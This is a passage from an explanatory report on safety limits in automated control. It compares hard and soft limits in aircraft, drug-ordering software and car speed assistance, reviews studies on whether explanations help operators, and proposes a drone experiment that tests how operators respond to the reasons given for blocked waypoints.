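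Explanations alone made no significant difference to the score. The robot that both explained its actions and followed the participant's preference scored significantly higher than each of the other versions, although the evidence that it did better than following the preference alone was fairly weak (p = 0.036, in one of six pairwise comparisons). Participants found the robot that explained its actions but ignored their preference less sociable than any other version, including the one that did neither.

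The participants watched a robot and did not have their own choices blocked. The result is still a reason to offer operators a permitted alternative close to what they wanted, along with a justification. The study varied whether the robot explained itself but not when, so it cannot show that the shield timed the explanations well.

### Limits that pilots can feel

Text is only one way to present a restriction, and often the slowest.

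| Form | Advantage under time pressure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Can give causes and conditions | Takes seconds to read |
| Diagram | Shows distance and direction at a glance | Works only if the operator looks at it |
| Sound | Reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere | Other alarms can mask it |
| Force on the controls | Acts immediately on the hand that is giving the command | Conveys little about the cause |

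Much of the evidence on force comes from aviation. Many modern airliners have flight envelope protection, a safety filter that changes a pilot's commands to keep speed, angle and load within limits. The sidestick has no mechanical link to the wings and tail, so pilots cannot feel these changes.

*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) cites the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. After a sensor failure, the aircraft switched to a mode with less protection, and the pilots pulled it into a stall. The only stall warning was a sound, which another warning masked at first.

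Van Baelen and colleagues tested three kinds of feedback through the stick in flight simulators. In each experiment, pilots had to recover from windshear, a sudden change in the wind that forced them to fly close to the limits.

| Feedback | Pilots who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A tick at the edge of the safe range, shaking near a stall, growing stiffness and a shifting rest position | 11 Airbus pilots | No significant change in performance, safety or workload |
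| Ticks with a direction, once a second, stronger further beyond the limit, plus shaking near a stall | 24 private or light-aircraft pilots | No significant overall change, but possibly faster learning |
| Growing stiffness and a shifting rest position | 12 pilots | Safer than the ticks on the first run |

In the second experiment, pilots lost an average of 286 metres of altitude with the ticks and 294 metres without them. On the first run of the third experiment, pilots lost an average of 316 metres with force feedback, while a group without feedback lost 394 metres. On a measure that combines the size and duration of stall-limit violations, pilots with force feedback also did significantly better than those who had received ticks in the earlier experiment. But the difference from the group without feedback was not significant (p = 0.1), so the evidence that force feedback helps immediately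 is weaker than it first appears.

Performance also got worse when the researchers removed the force. They recommend ticks for training and force for normal operation, as long as the force is always available. That condition is hard to meet if the fault that weakens the protection also disables the feedback.

A pilot can feel from the force on the stick which way not to push, but not necessarily why. When Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) tested a similar stick, participants could correctly identify the limiting action but did not consistently recognise what had changed in the aircraft's condition.

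### Adding a display to the stick

de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, added the missing cause to the pilot's main display. Separate symbols showed the limits on airspeed, bank angle, load and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines when it stalls). A yellow line marked the start of the protected zone and a red line the actual limit. The symbol thickened as the force on the stick grew, so a pilot could see which limit was causing it.

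Fifteen Airbus pilots and one flight instructor each made six measured flights with the standard display and six with the new one. The stick gave force feedback throughout. Twelve of the 16 preferred the new display, and in windshear the participants were significantly less likely to feel that they lacked essential information when they used it.

Their flying changed less, and the new display made no significant difference to performance or workload. Pilots did spend significantly less time beyond the speed and bank limits during the approach, but the researchers had set the first bank limit at 15° instead of the usual 33° to make sure pilots would reach it.

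Showing pilots the exact limit can lead them to fly right up to it. Two pilots crashed in windshear, both while using the new display. One said he had relied on the angle-of-attack symbol instead of the standard procedure. De Rooij and colleagues suspect that the symbol encouraged pilots to raise the nose too far, and suggest capping it.

The pilots were poor at predicting what they would use. Several called the load indicator extremely useful at the briefing but changed their minds after flying with it, and 11 of the 16 ultimately wanted to remove it.

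### A message for a blocked waypoint

For the drone with 6 units of battery, a short message could be:

> Going there could leave too little battery to get home. Hover for one move or return.

A detailed version could appear if the operator asks for more:

> You have 6 units of battery and need 8 to fly there. If the wind blows on every move, the drone will arrive with 4 units and run out on the way back, one move short of base. You can hover for one move or return. This limit allows for wind on every move. If that is unrealistic here, you can report it after the flight.

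The short message has 16 words and takes about 4 seconds to read, while the detailed one has 64 words and takes about 16 seconds. With the spare time assumed in the toy case, the short message would cause missed deadlines about 7% of the time and the detailed one about 27%. Only the short message is below the 22% limit, so it should appear when a choice is blocked. The map could also show the route home and mark where the battery would run out.

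A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.002 would need a different reason: "Even if you then fly straight home, about 4 in 1,000 such flights would run out of battery. The limit is 2 in 1,000." If closed airspace also blocks the waypoint, either reason has to include that too.

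## Deciding whether the operator may override

The message in the battery example tells an operator who disagrees to report the limit after the flight. It offers no way to fly to the waypoint now, so the restriction is a hard limit. With a soft limit, the operator could fly there anyway, perhaps after confirming the choice or giving a reason.

A shield's proof is an argument for hard limits because it covers only the actions on the list. If the operator flies further out from distance 2 with 6 units of battery, the drone leaves the winning region even in calm air and enters a state where the table has no entries. But the proof does not establish that the model is right, and people who disagree about overrides mostly disagree about how often the model is wrong and whether operators can tell when it is.

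### Who is more likely to be wrong

Li and colleagues say they believe it is unsafe for automation to override human inputs, especially because the environment is hard to model fully, but they did not test this. Their 2014 algorithm alerts drivers to take over. They contrast it with a design that predicts the driver's behaviour, measures the level of threat and overrides the driver accordingly.

In the battery example, the right decision can depend on the wind, which is outside the model. Suppose the drone is worth 400 points and a new picture 25, as in the surveillance game that students played for money. If gusts are occasional, going out with 6 units carries a 0.37% risk of losing the drone, an expected loss of about 1.5 points, so the picture is worth the risk. If the wind persists for whole flights, the risk is 10% and the expected loss is 40 points, more than the picture is worth. An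 operator who can see the weather may know which case applies, but the worst-case shield blocks the move in both.

The argument for hard limits is that operators often know less than the software, or have no time to use what they know. They may be startled, overloaded or misinformed. In 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 crashed after a pilot's excessive rudder inputs broke off its tail fin. A limit on those inputs could have prevented the accident.

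If a pilot loses consciousness, the system must act without the pilot's input, but it can still let an alert pilot cancel the action. The case for a limit that operators cannot override therefore depends on operators who are conscious and would make the wrong choice.

### Two kinds of limit in airliners

Airbus and Boeing chose different answers for flight envelope protection. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full protection. In normal operation, its computers keep the load on the aircraft between −1 and 2.5 times its weight (−1 g to 2.5 g), however hard the pilot pulls or pushes. They also limit the bank angle φ to 67°. In a level turn, the load in g is

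load = 1 / cos φ

which is about 2.6 at 67°, so the two limits nearly coincide.

The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The controls push back harder as the pilot goes past a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can override it without taking extra time. An Airbus crew can also get past the limits by selecting another control mode, but only if they know how and have time.

Supporters of soft limits point to China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled into a near-vertical dive in 1985 after an engine lost power. The crew recovered at about 10,000 feet by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, which damaged the tail. Supporters argue that a hard limit of 2.5 g would have made that recovery impossible. Airbus replied that the protection on an A320 would have prevented the dive. Both claims could be true, since the same limits can prevent most dives and make the remaining ones harder to escape.

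Hard limits can also give pilots more freedom in an emergency. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft can pull the stick all the way back without working out how much load the wings can take. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could pull fully back without stalling, but the protection also kept the aircraft below the highest angle of attack it could physically have reached. Single accidents illustrate the trade-off but are not enough to determine which design saves more lives.

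### Limits that disappear when sensors fail

A hard limit needs reliable measurements. When sensors or computers fail, an Airbus switches to a control law, or flight-control mode, with fewer protections. The table shows a simplified version of the A330's control laws.

| Control law | Example of a cause | Protections left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant failure | Load, bank, pitch, speed and stall |
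| Alternate 1 | One source of air data fails | Load and bank; stall protection may be lost |
| Alternate 2 | Two sources of air data fail | Load only |
| Direct | All three inertial reference units fail | None |

This arrangement avoids enforcing a limit based on readings known to be bad. But it removes protection just when the pilots are dealing with a failure, and pilots who have learned that the aircraft will not stall have to remember that it now can. Air France flight 447 was in alternate law when it stalled.

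Undetected errors cause the opposite problem. In 2008, one of the data units on Qantas flight 72, an A330, sent false readings, and the flight computers pushed the nose down although the pilots had not commanded it. An operator's override is most useful in such a case, because computers that have not detected the error will not withdraw the limit themselves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An override is of little use to operators who don't know what they are overriding. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and crews learned about it only after the first crash.

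In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could counter MCAS by moving the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but the system could then start again a few seconds later. They could also turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches.

On the first flight, the captain countered MCAS again and again without using the cutout switches. The crew had never heard of MCAS, and the repeated movements did not suggest a single cause to them. The second crew, who had received instructions issued after the first crash, used the switches. They then had to turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel, but could not do so at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

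MCAS was therefore nominally a soft limit, but one crew didn't know how to override it and the other wasn't strong enough to. Boeing's redesign makes false activation less likely and the override easier. It compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits its effect so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column.

Pilots need to understand soft limits more than hard ones. A hard limit based on correct readings protects even a pilot who has never heard of it. Under a soft limit, the pilot has to decide whether the system is right, so the override can be useless without an explanation.

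### A late intervention that fighter pilots accepted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet to keep it from hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. When almost no time is left to avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot does not have to do anything but, according to Defence Blog, can override the system.

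Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, despite its potential to save lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an air safety presentation that traces the system's development back to at least 1983. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or endanger the aircraft.

The designers therefore ranked their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. An intervention is a nuisance if the pilot had the situation under control, so the system prevents nuisances by waiting until a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Air Force Magazine reports that in the first save, in 2014, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep attack dive at the last possible second.

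This is a last-resort filter, which drivers in the racing simulator liked less than a smooth one. One likely reason for the difference is that the drivers' filter was active about a fifth of the time, whereas a fighter pilot can fly many missions without an intervention. A smooth filter that began correcting early would constantly annoy a pilot who deliberately flies close to the ground.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on factors including an algorithm free of nuisance interventions, a pull-up similar to the one pilots would choose themselves, and training in which they could verify the system's reliability. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in the system during the first year of *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Interviews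 show what pilots think affects their trust, but they are weaker evidence of what a pilot would do during an unexpected pull-up.

The results in service have been good. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 fatalities. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. These totals do not include unnecessary interventions, so they don't measure how well the designers met their second requirement. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, told Air University that pilots had come to appreciate the system and that "it does not interfere very often".

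The system has to act by default because some of the pilots it saved could not have responded to a warning. Popular Science describes two who lost consciousness under high g-forces. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

### A nearly hard stop in two hospitals

Medical researchers have run a randomised trial of a restriction that was hard to override, a kind of evidence aviation mostly lacks. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may display an alert about a dangerous combination. A soft stop lets the doctor dismiss the alert and continue, while a hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes another step, usually calling the pharmacy.

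*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that their team published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already normal practice. In the other group, the software refused the order.

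The alert stated that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get around it by calling the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

| Measure | Nearly hard stop | Phone call from pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
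| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (in the control group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
| Patients with treatment delays or omissions linked to the alert | 4 | Not applicable |

The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell from 86.5% to 43%, or by about half. Strom and Schinnar describe the intervention group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, which overstates the change in likelihood when an event is this common. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

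The four affected patients were among the 52 whose orders triggered the alert. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin, one a day late and one three days late. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

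The trial could not show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not measure how many bleeds it prevented. It does show that an available override can fail, since all four patients were in a group whose clinicians could have phoned to override the alert. The case also differs from a safety game in which the shield always leaves a safe action open. For a patient who needs both drugs, each choice has a risk, and blocking one does not make the other safe.

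### What soft stops achieve

Soft stops have the opposite weakness. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of the alerts. Many of those overrides may have been appropriate, since alerts often concern interactions that do not matter for the patient. The proportion of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. Only five studies assessed clinical outcomes.

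Computerized alerts generally seem to change prescribing. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found a benefit in 58 of 69 studies. The benefit was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in studies of other designs (50 of 56), which suggests that weaker methods overstate it. Few studies measured patient outcomes, but most of those reported an improvement. The review groups alerts by whether they require a response, so it does not show whether hard stops work better than soft ones.

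Hard stops probably work best when they are rare. TechTarget reports on a review that included two studies in which clinicians accepted hard stops well, and one of those studies attributed this to how rarely the stops occurred. The reviewers also warned that designs without user testing are more likely to have unintended consequences. Both points match the experience with Auto-GCAS.

### Making an override possible but costly

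Between a hard limit and a button marked "ignore", designers can make an override cost something.

| Cost to the operator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra force | Pushing past a limit on the Boeing 777 | Reveals little about whether the limit is right |
| A stated reason | Typing why a drug is needed despite an allergy | Becomes a routine |
| Delay | Calling the pharmacy before an order goes through | Amounts to refusal in an emergency |
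| A second person's approval | A co-signature for a dangerous drug | Needs someone who is available and pays attention |

Requiring a reason for each override does little by itself to deter overrides or explain them. Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*, cite a review of allergy alerts in which 13 of 14 hospital systems allowed overrides and required a reason for them. Clinicians overrode 97% of the alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons given for overriding drug interaction alerts, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about why clinicians had ignored the alerts.

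Abu Esba and colleagues describe a stricter system at a group of Saudi hospitals. A patient there had come to harm after the prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse all bypassed an allergy alert. The new system requires a second prescriber to approve or reject the order, but only if the patient has had a severe reaction to the same ingredient. The designers voted against including related drugs because many of those warnings would be wrong and would push doctors towards worse treatments. If the second prescriber approves, the software automatically orders an emergency kit for allergic reactions.

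Attaching the kit is a useful idea for shields too. For instance, overriding the battery limit could alert a recovery team and mark emergency landing sites. The hospitals planned to monitor the new system for two years, and Abu Esba and colleagues had no results yet. Three people had already missed the original alert, so requiring a fourth signature does not guarantee that someone will notice the next one.

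How difficult it should be for a drone operator to override a restriction depends on the time available. An operator planning a route can wait a minute for a supervisor, but when the operator has to avoid another aircraft, a confirmation that takes more than a second or two is almost the same as not allowing the override.

### What European law requires

EU law has required a soft limit for speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The car must warn a driver who exceeds the speed limit, for example with a sound or by pushing back on the accelerator, and some systems reduce the speed themselves. But the driver must still be able to go faster, usually by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can also switch the system off until the next time the car starts. A soft limit suits a system that can misread a road sign or use an outdated map.

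Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets broader rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run a public water supply. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

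These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water supply. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Cars and aircraft largely fall under their own safety laws, so Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

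Article 14's implications for a shield are unclear. If a shield on a water company's valves counts as a high-risk AI system, its output includes the block on opening a valve, and the article seems to support letting the operator override that block. However, the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for limits the operator cannot override, and an override that floods a town would probably not be appropriate. A shield that only applies rules written by people might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

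### When each kind of limit makes sense

A simple calculation brings the main conditions together. Let p be the share of blocks that are mistaken. Let q be the probability that the operator overrides a mistaken block, and r the probability that they override a correct one. Allowing overrides reduces the expected harm if

p × q × M > (1 − p) × r × C

where M is the cost of obeying a mistaken block and C is the expected cost of overriding a correct one.

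Suppose that 10% of blocks are mistaken and that overriding a correct block does 20 times as much harm as obeying a mistaken one. Allowing overrides would then reduce the expected harm only if the operator were more than 180 times as likely to override a mistaken block as a correct one. Few people could manage that, so a hard limit is better. If half of the blocks are mistaken and overriding a correct one does only twice as much harm as obeying a mistaken one, the operator need only be more than twice as likely to override a mistaken block.

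Even that can be too much to expect of people who see many alerts. If clinicians override 80% of alerts and half of the alerts are mistaken, they must be overriding at least 60% of the correct ones. They therefore override mistaken alerts at most 1.7 times as often as correct ones. Removing mistaken alerts would then help more than debating whether clinicians may override them.

Hard limits therefore suit rules that rest on reliable measurements and protect against irreversible harm, when the operator has little time and rarely knows more than the software. Hard limits also require a safe action that is always available, which the hospital patients did not have. Soft limits suit cases where the rule has known exceptions, the model is uncertain, or the operator can see something the sensors cannot. The operator also needs enough time and information to use the override well.

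A single mission can have both hard and soft rules. In the drone study, the rule to reach the landing site after a low-battery signal could be hard, and the rule to leave the restricted zone could be soft, because an authority may open the zone. An engineer would compute one table from all the rules and another from the hard rules alone. The map would show a waypoint as open if both tables permit it, amber if only the second does, and grey if neither does.

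An operator who picks an amber waypoint might break the zone rule, but the second table still guarantees that the drone can reach the landing site in time. The message could read, "This may keep you in the restricted zone too long. You will still be able to land in time. Continue only if you have clearance."

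## Testing whether explanations help operators

The message for an amber waypoint is useful only if operators understand it and make better decisions because of it. Experiments can test whether they do, but the result depends on which outcome the researchers measure.

| Outcome | A way to measure it with a drone operator |
|---|---|
| Understanding the restriction | Ask what would have to change for the grey waypoint to become available |
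| Choosing a good alternative | Check whether the next move keeps the mission possible |
| Predicting the next restriction | Hide the colours and ask which waypoints the shield will block |
| Noticing a wrong restriction | Count reports of wrong blocks and of correct ones |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire, brain activity or performance on a second task |
| Trust | Use a questionnaire |
| Acceptance | Record whether operators leave the shield switched on |

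An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. For example, an operator may know that the battery must not run out away from base and still fail to predict which waypoints the shield will block. Suppose the drone is at distance 3 with 8 units of battery. Flying one move further and then home takes five moves, which use 5 units in calm air, so the operator expects the next waypoint to be open. The shield blocks it because five moves in wind would use 10 units.

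*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarises a seminar on how to evaluate explainable AI. It distinguishes perceived understanding, which people report, from actual understanding, which researchers have to test. It also distinguishes trust from reliance, where reliance means what people do with a system's output. An operator may distrust a shield and still obey it because the software offers no other choice.

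### Feeling informed

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is a poor predictor of the others. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people a series of curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted that stretch. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only part of the stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

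| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the pattern | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Prediction accuracy fell almost to chance in the lower two groups, yet more than a third of these participants said they understood how the AI worked. A fourth group, with 85% overlap, got 62.5% of its predictions right, but the study was too small to show whether that loss of accuracy was real.

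A shield's explanation can match the shield's computation exactly, so the top row is the closest comparison. Even in that row, 28 of the 51 participants got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right, and their ratings of the explanations barely correlated with their scores. The other 23 predicted well, but only 12 of them could describe the pattern. Some may have learned to use the heat map without working out the AI's rule, or been unable to put the rule into words. A test of a shield should therefore ask operators both to predict restrictions and to explain them.

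Numbers can also create a false sense of understanding. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. Participants with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in a robot whose only explanations were numbers. These were the robot's internal value estimates, which cannot show why it chose an action. Some participants without an AI background thought the robot was intelligent because they could not understand its numbers. Operators could put the same unwarranted faith in a shield that displays "risk 0.0037".

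Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible cyberattacks, and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept explained results even from less accurate software, if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. Analysts who sort incoming alerts wanted a short reason and a next step, while those who hunt for hidden threats wanted to see how the model worked.

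These are stated preferences, so they do not show that explanations led to better decisions. Rastogi and colleagues also describe a simulated comparison in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. They do not report the number of participants or a statistical test for that figure, so it adds little to the evidence from the interviews.

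### Lower workload, but not better decisions

Evidence that explanations improve decisions is weaker than evidence that people want them. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants made predictions from two datasets. On census data, seeing an AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but adding an explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On data about criminal defendants, neither the AI's prediction nor the explanation helped significantly.

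A recent cybersecurity experiment, *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Its 139 participants did a task about blocking malicious internet domains. Explanations neither increased perceived workload nor improved performance. Participants who knew the field reported lower trust after working with the explained system. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI drew the line made some cases seem more ambiguous. Lower trust would be useful if it helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but the lack of improvement in performance suggests that it did not.

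Explanations had a more favourable effect on workload in air traffic control. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that suggests new routes when aircraft are about to come too close together. Their participants were 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. One version showed only the suggested route. The other added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had tried, with green for those that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and red for those that did not.

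This heat map resembles the display of a preemptive shield. When participants saw the heat map, their brain recordings indicated a lower workload (p = 0.034), and they were more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). Neither effect differed significantly between experts and students. The heat map accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in the workload measure, though most of the rest came from differences between people.

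Lower workload can mean that the heat map made the situation clearer, or that controllers checked the suggestion less carefully. The study does not show which is true, because it did not measure whether controllers resolved conflicts better. Participants saw no difference in how much the two versions would help their work.

In interviews, the experts favoured the version without the heat map, although they wanted more explainability before they would trust such a tool. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants considered it more valuable for training and planning than for live control. They also feared relying too much on the AI and losing skill. Some, especially students, doubted their own solutions when the AI suggested something different.

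### General rules or particular cases

An explanation can describe how a system usually decides or why it made one particular decision. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, compared the two with 40 participants. They supervised a simulated firefighting robot, which made some decisions itself and left the morally sensitive ones to them. Participants could also take decisions away from the robot or hand them back.

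Half of the participants saw how the temperature, the smoke and other factors contributed to the robot's assessment of the current situation. The other half saw a general rule about when the robot leaves a decision to the human. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how often they took over a decision.

This result does not show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. With 20 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none. How often participants took over a decision is also hard to interpret, because taking over helps only when the robot would have decided badly.

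Some of the general rules were also poor reasons. In one message, the robot asked the human to decide because the situation was too sensitive, adding that such situations exceed its threshold in 30.77% of cases. A participant could reasonably have concluded that the robot should usually make such decisions itself. The firefighting study therefore provides little evidence about the general rules without exceptions that a worst-case shield can give, such as "going further out from distance 2 requires at least 8 units".

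### When a wrong answer comes with a convincing reason

An explanation is most valuable for safety if it helps people notice that the system is wrong. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer et al., 2025) tested this with 136 people, using a bird identification quiz to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants named the bird in a photo, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. Each person saw 12 birds, three for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation.

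An explanation counted as right if it matched the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. One group saw three example photos as the explanation, and the other read a short description. If the AI mistook one warbler for another, a right photo explanation showed three photos of the species the AI named, and a wrong one included at least two photos of other species.

The key measure is how often participants who first gave the right answer kept it after the AI gave a wrong one. Experts kept their answer 57% of the time when they saw photos that did not fit the AI's answer, and 29% of the time when the photos did fit. With written descriptions, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

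The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether photos that fitted the AI's answer misled experts or photos that didn't fit warned them. Either way, an explanation that fitted the answer did not show that the answer was right. But when the AI was right, non-experts corrected their own mistakes 26 percentage points more often if the photos fitted.

This matters for shields because the block and the reason come from the same model. If the model is wrong, the shield will usually give a reason consistent with its wrong block, and the bird experts did worst in that situation. People need an explanation they can check against the world. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) included such explanations in a maze experiment. The AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall.

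A shield's reason could contain a similar clue. "The battery is too low" gives an operator little to check, but "in steady wind, 6 units would run out one move short of base" includes a battery reading and an assumption about the weather. If the gauge shows 9 units, the operator can see that the shield has the wrong reading.

### From advice to restrictions

In most of these experiments, participants could reject the AI's suggestions. Operators cannot reject a hard limit, so over-reliance cannot be measured in the usual way, by how often people follow wrong advice. Operators can still rely too much on the system, for example by no longer checking the battery because every open waypoint seems safe, or by accepting a wrong block without reporting it.

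People also can't ignore a hard limit they disagree with, as they could ignore advice, so they may look for a way round it or switch the shield off. The clinicians in the warfarin trial could get past the alert by entering one particular reason for the prescription. Similarly, a drone operator might enter a false wind forecast. A detailed explanation could make this easier, because an operator who learns that the limit assumes steady wind also learns which setting to change.

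Operators also need skills of their own for when the shield fails or runs out of permitted actions. Lap times in the 83-driver racing study suggested that assistance may slow learning. The content of an explanation may also affect learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice a person was likely to make. The contrastive explanations improved participants' own decision-making skills without making their assisted decisions less accurate, but participants still relied too much on the AI.

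That system had to predict what a person would choose. A shield that explains a block when the operator clicks a grey waypoint already has the operator's choice, so contrastive explanations should be easier to produce. They also need to be correct. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards.

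No experiment appears to have varied the reason given for a hard restriction while keeping the restriction the same. Several come close, but the racing study did not vary its arrows, the shield of Angelopoulos and colleagues restricted a robot and not a person, and the pilots in the study by de Rooij and colleagues could fly past the limits. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) tested a shield with people who used a keyboard to interact with a simulated robot, but that shield also acted on the robot. The researchers measured unsafe runs and travel time, not the effect of explanations.

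The existing studies therefore suggest what to test, but they cannot show how operators would respond to being told why a waypoint is grey. An explanation that does not improve decisions about advice might still help operators plan around a restriction, and one that makes operators more satisfied might also stop them from reporting a faulty shield.

### A test with one shield and three messages

A direct test would give every participant the same simulated drone, map and shield, and vary only the message that appears when they click a grey waypoint. For the move further out from distance 2 with 6 units of battery, the messages could be:

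| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| No reason | This waypoint is not available. |
| Rule | This waypoint is not available. The battery must not run out away from base. |
| Rule and consequence | This waypoint is not available. The battery must not run out away from base. With 6 units, steady wind would leave the drone one move short. |

The third message is also the longest, so a difference between the last two groups could come from its length. To prevent this, the researchers could lengthen the rule message to match by adding a sentence that gives no further reason, such as the time of the last map update. All three groups should see the same open waypoints, because a list of alternatives could help operators regardless of the reason.

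Participants would first fly practice missions in which every block is correct. The researchers could score each choice after a block by whether the mission's targets are still reachable. They would then hide the colours, turn off the messages and ask which moves the shield permits in new situations. The shield should block half of these moves, so that someone who always answers "blocked" scores no better than chance.

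The next stage would include wrong blocks, which participants could report with a button. Reporting should cost a little time and should not open the waypoint, because otherwise people would press the button whenever they wanted to go there. Two kinds of error would test different things:

- A faulty reading: the battery has 9 units, as the gauge on the screen shows, but the shield receives a reading of 6. Flying out and back takes four moves, which use at most 8 units, so the waypoint should be open.
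- An outdated model: the battery really has 6 units, but the briefing says that new propellers have cut the cost of a windy move from 2 units to 1.25. The same four moves now use at most 5 units.

The message that states the consequence should help with the faulty reading, because it gives a number that contradicts the gauge. It may not help with the outdated model, because it leaves out how much energy a windy move uses. If the result of the bird study applies here, the consistent reason could even make participants less likely to report the outdated model.

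The researchers would also have to count reports of correct blocks. A group that reports 80% of wrong blocks and 70% of correct ones is mostly suspicious of blocks in general. A group that reports 60% of wrong blocks and 10% of correct ones catches fewer errors but is much better at telling the two apart.

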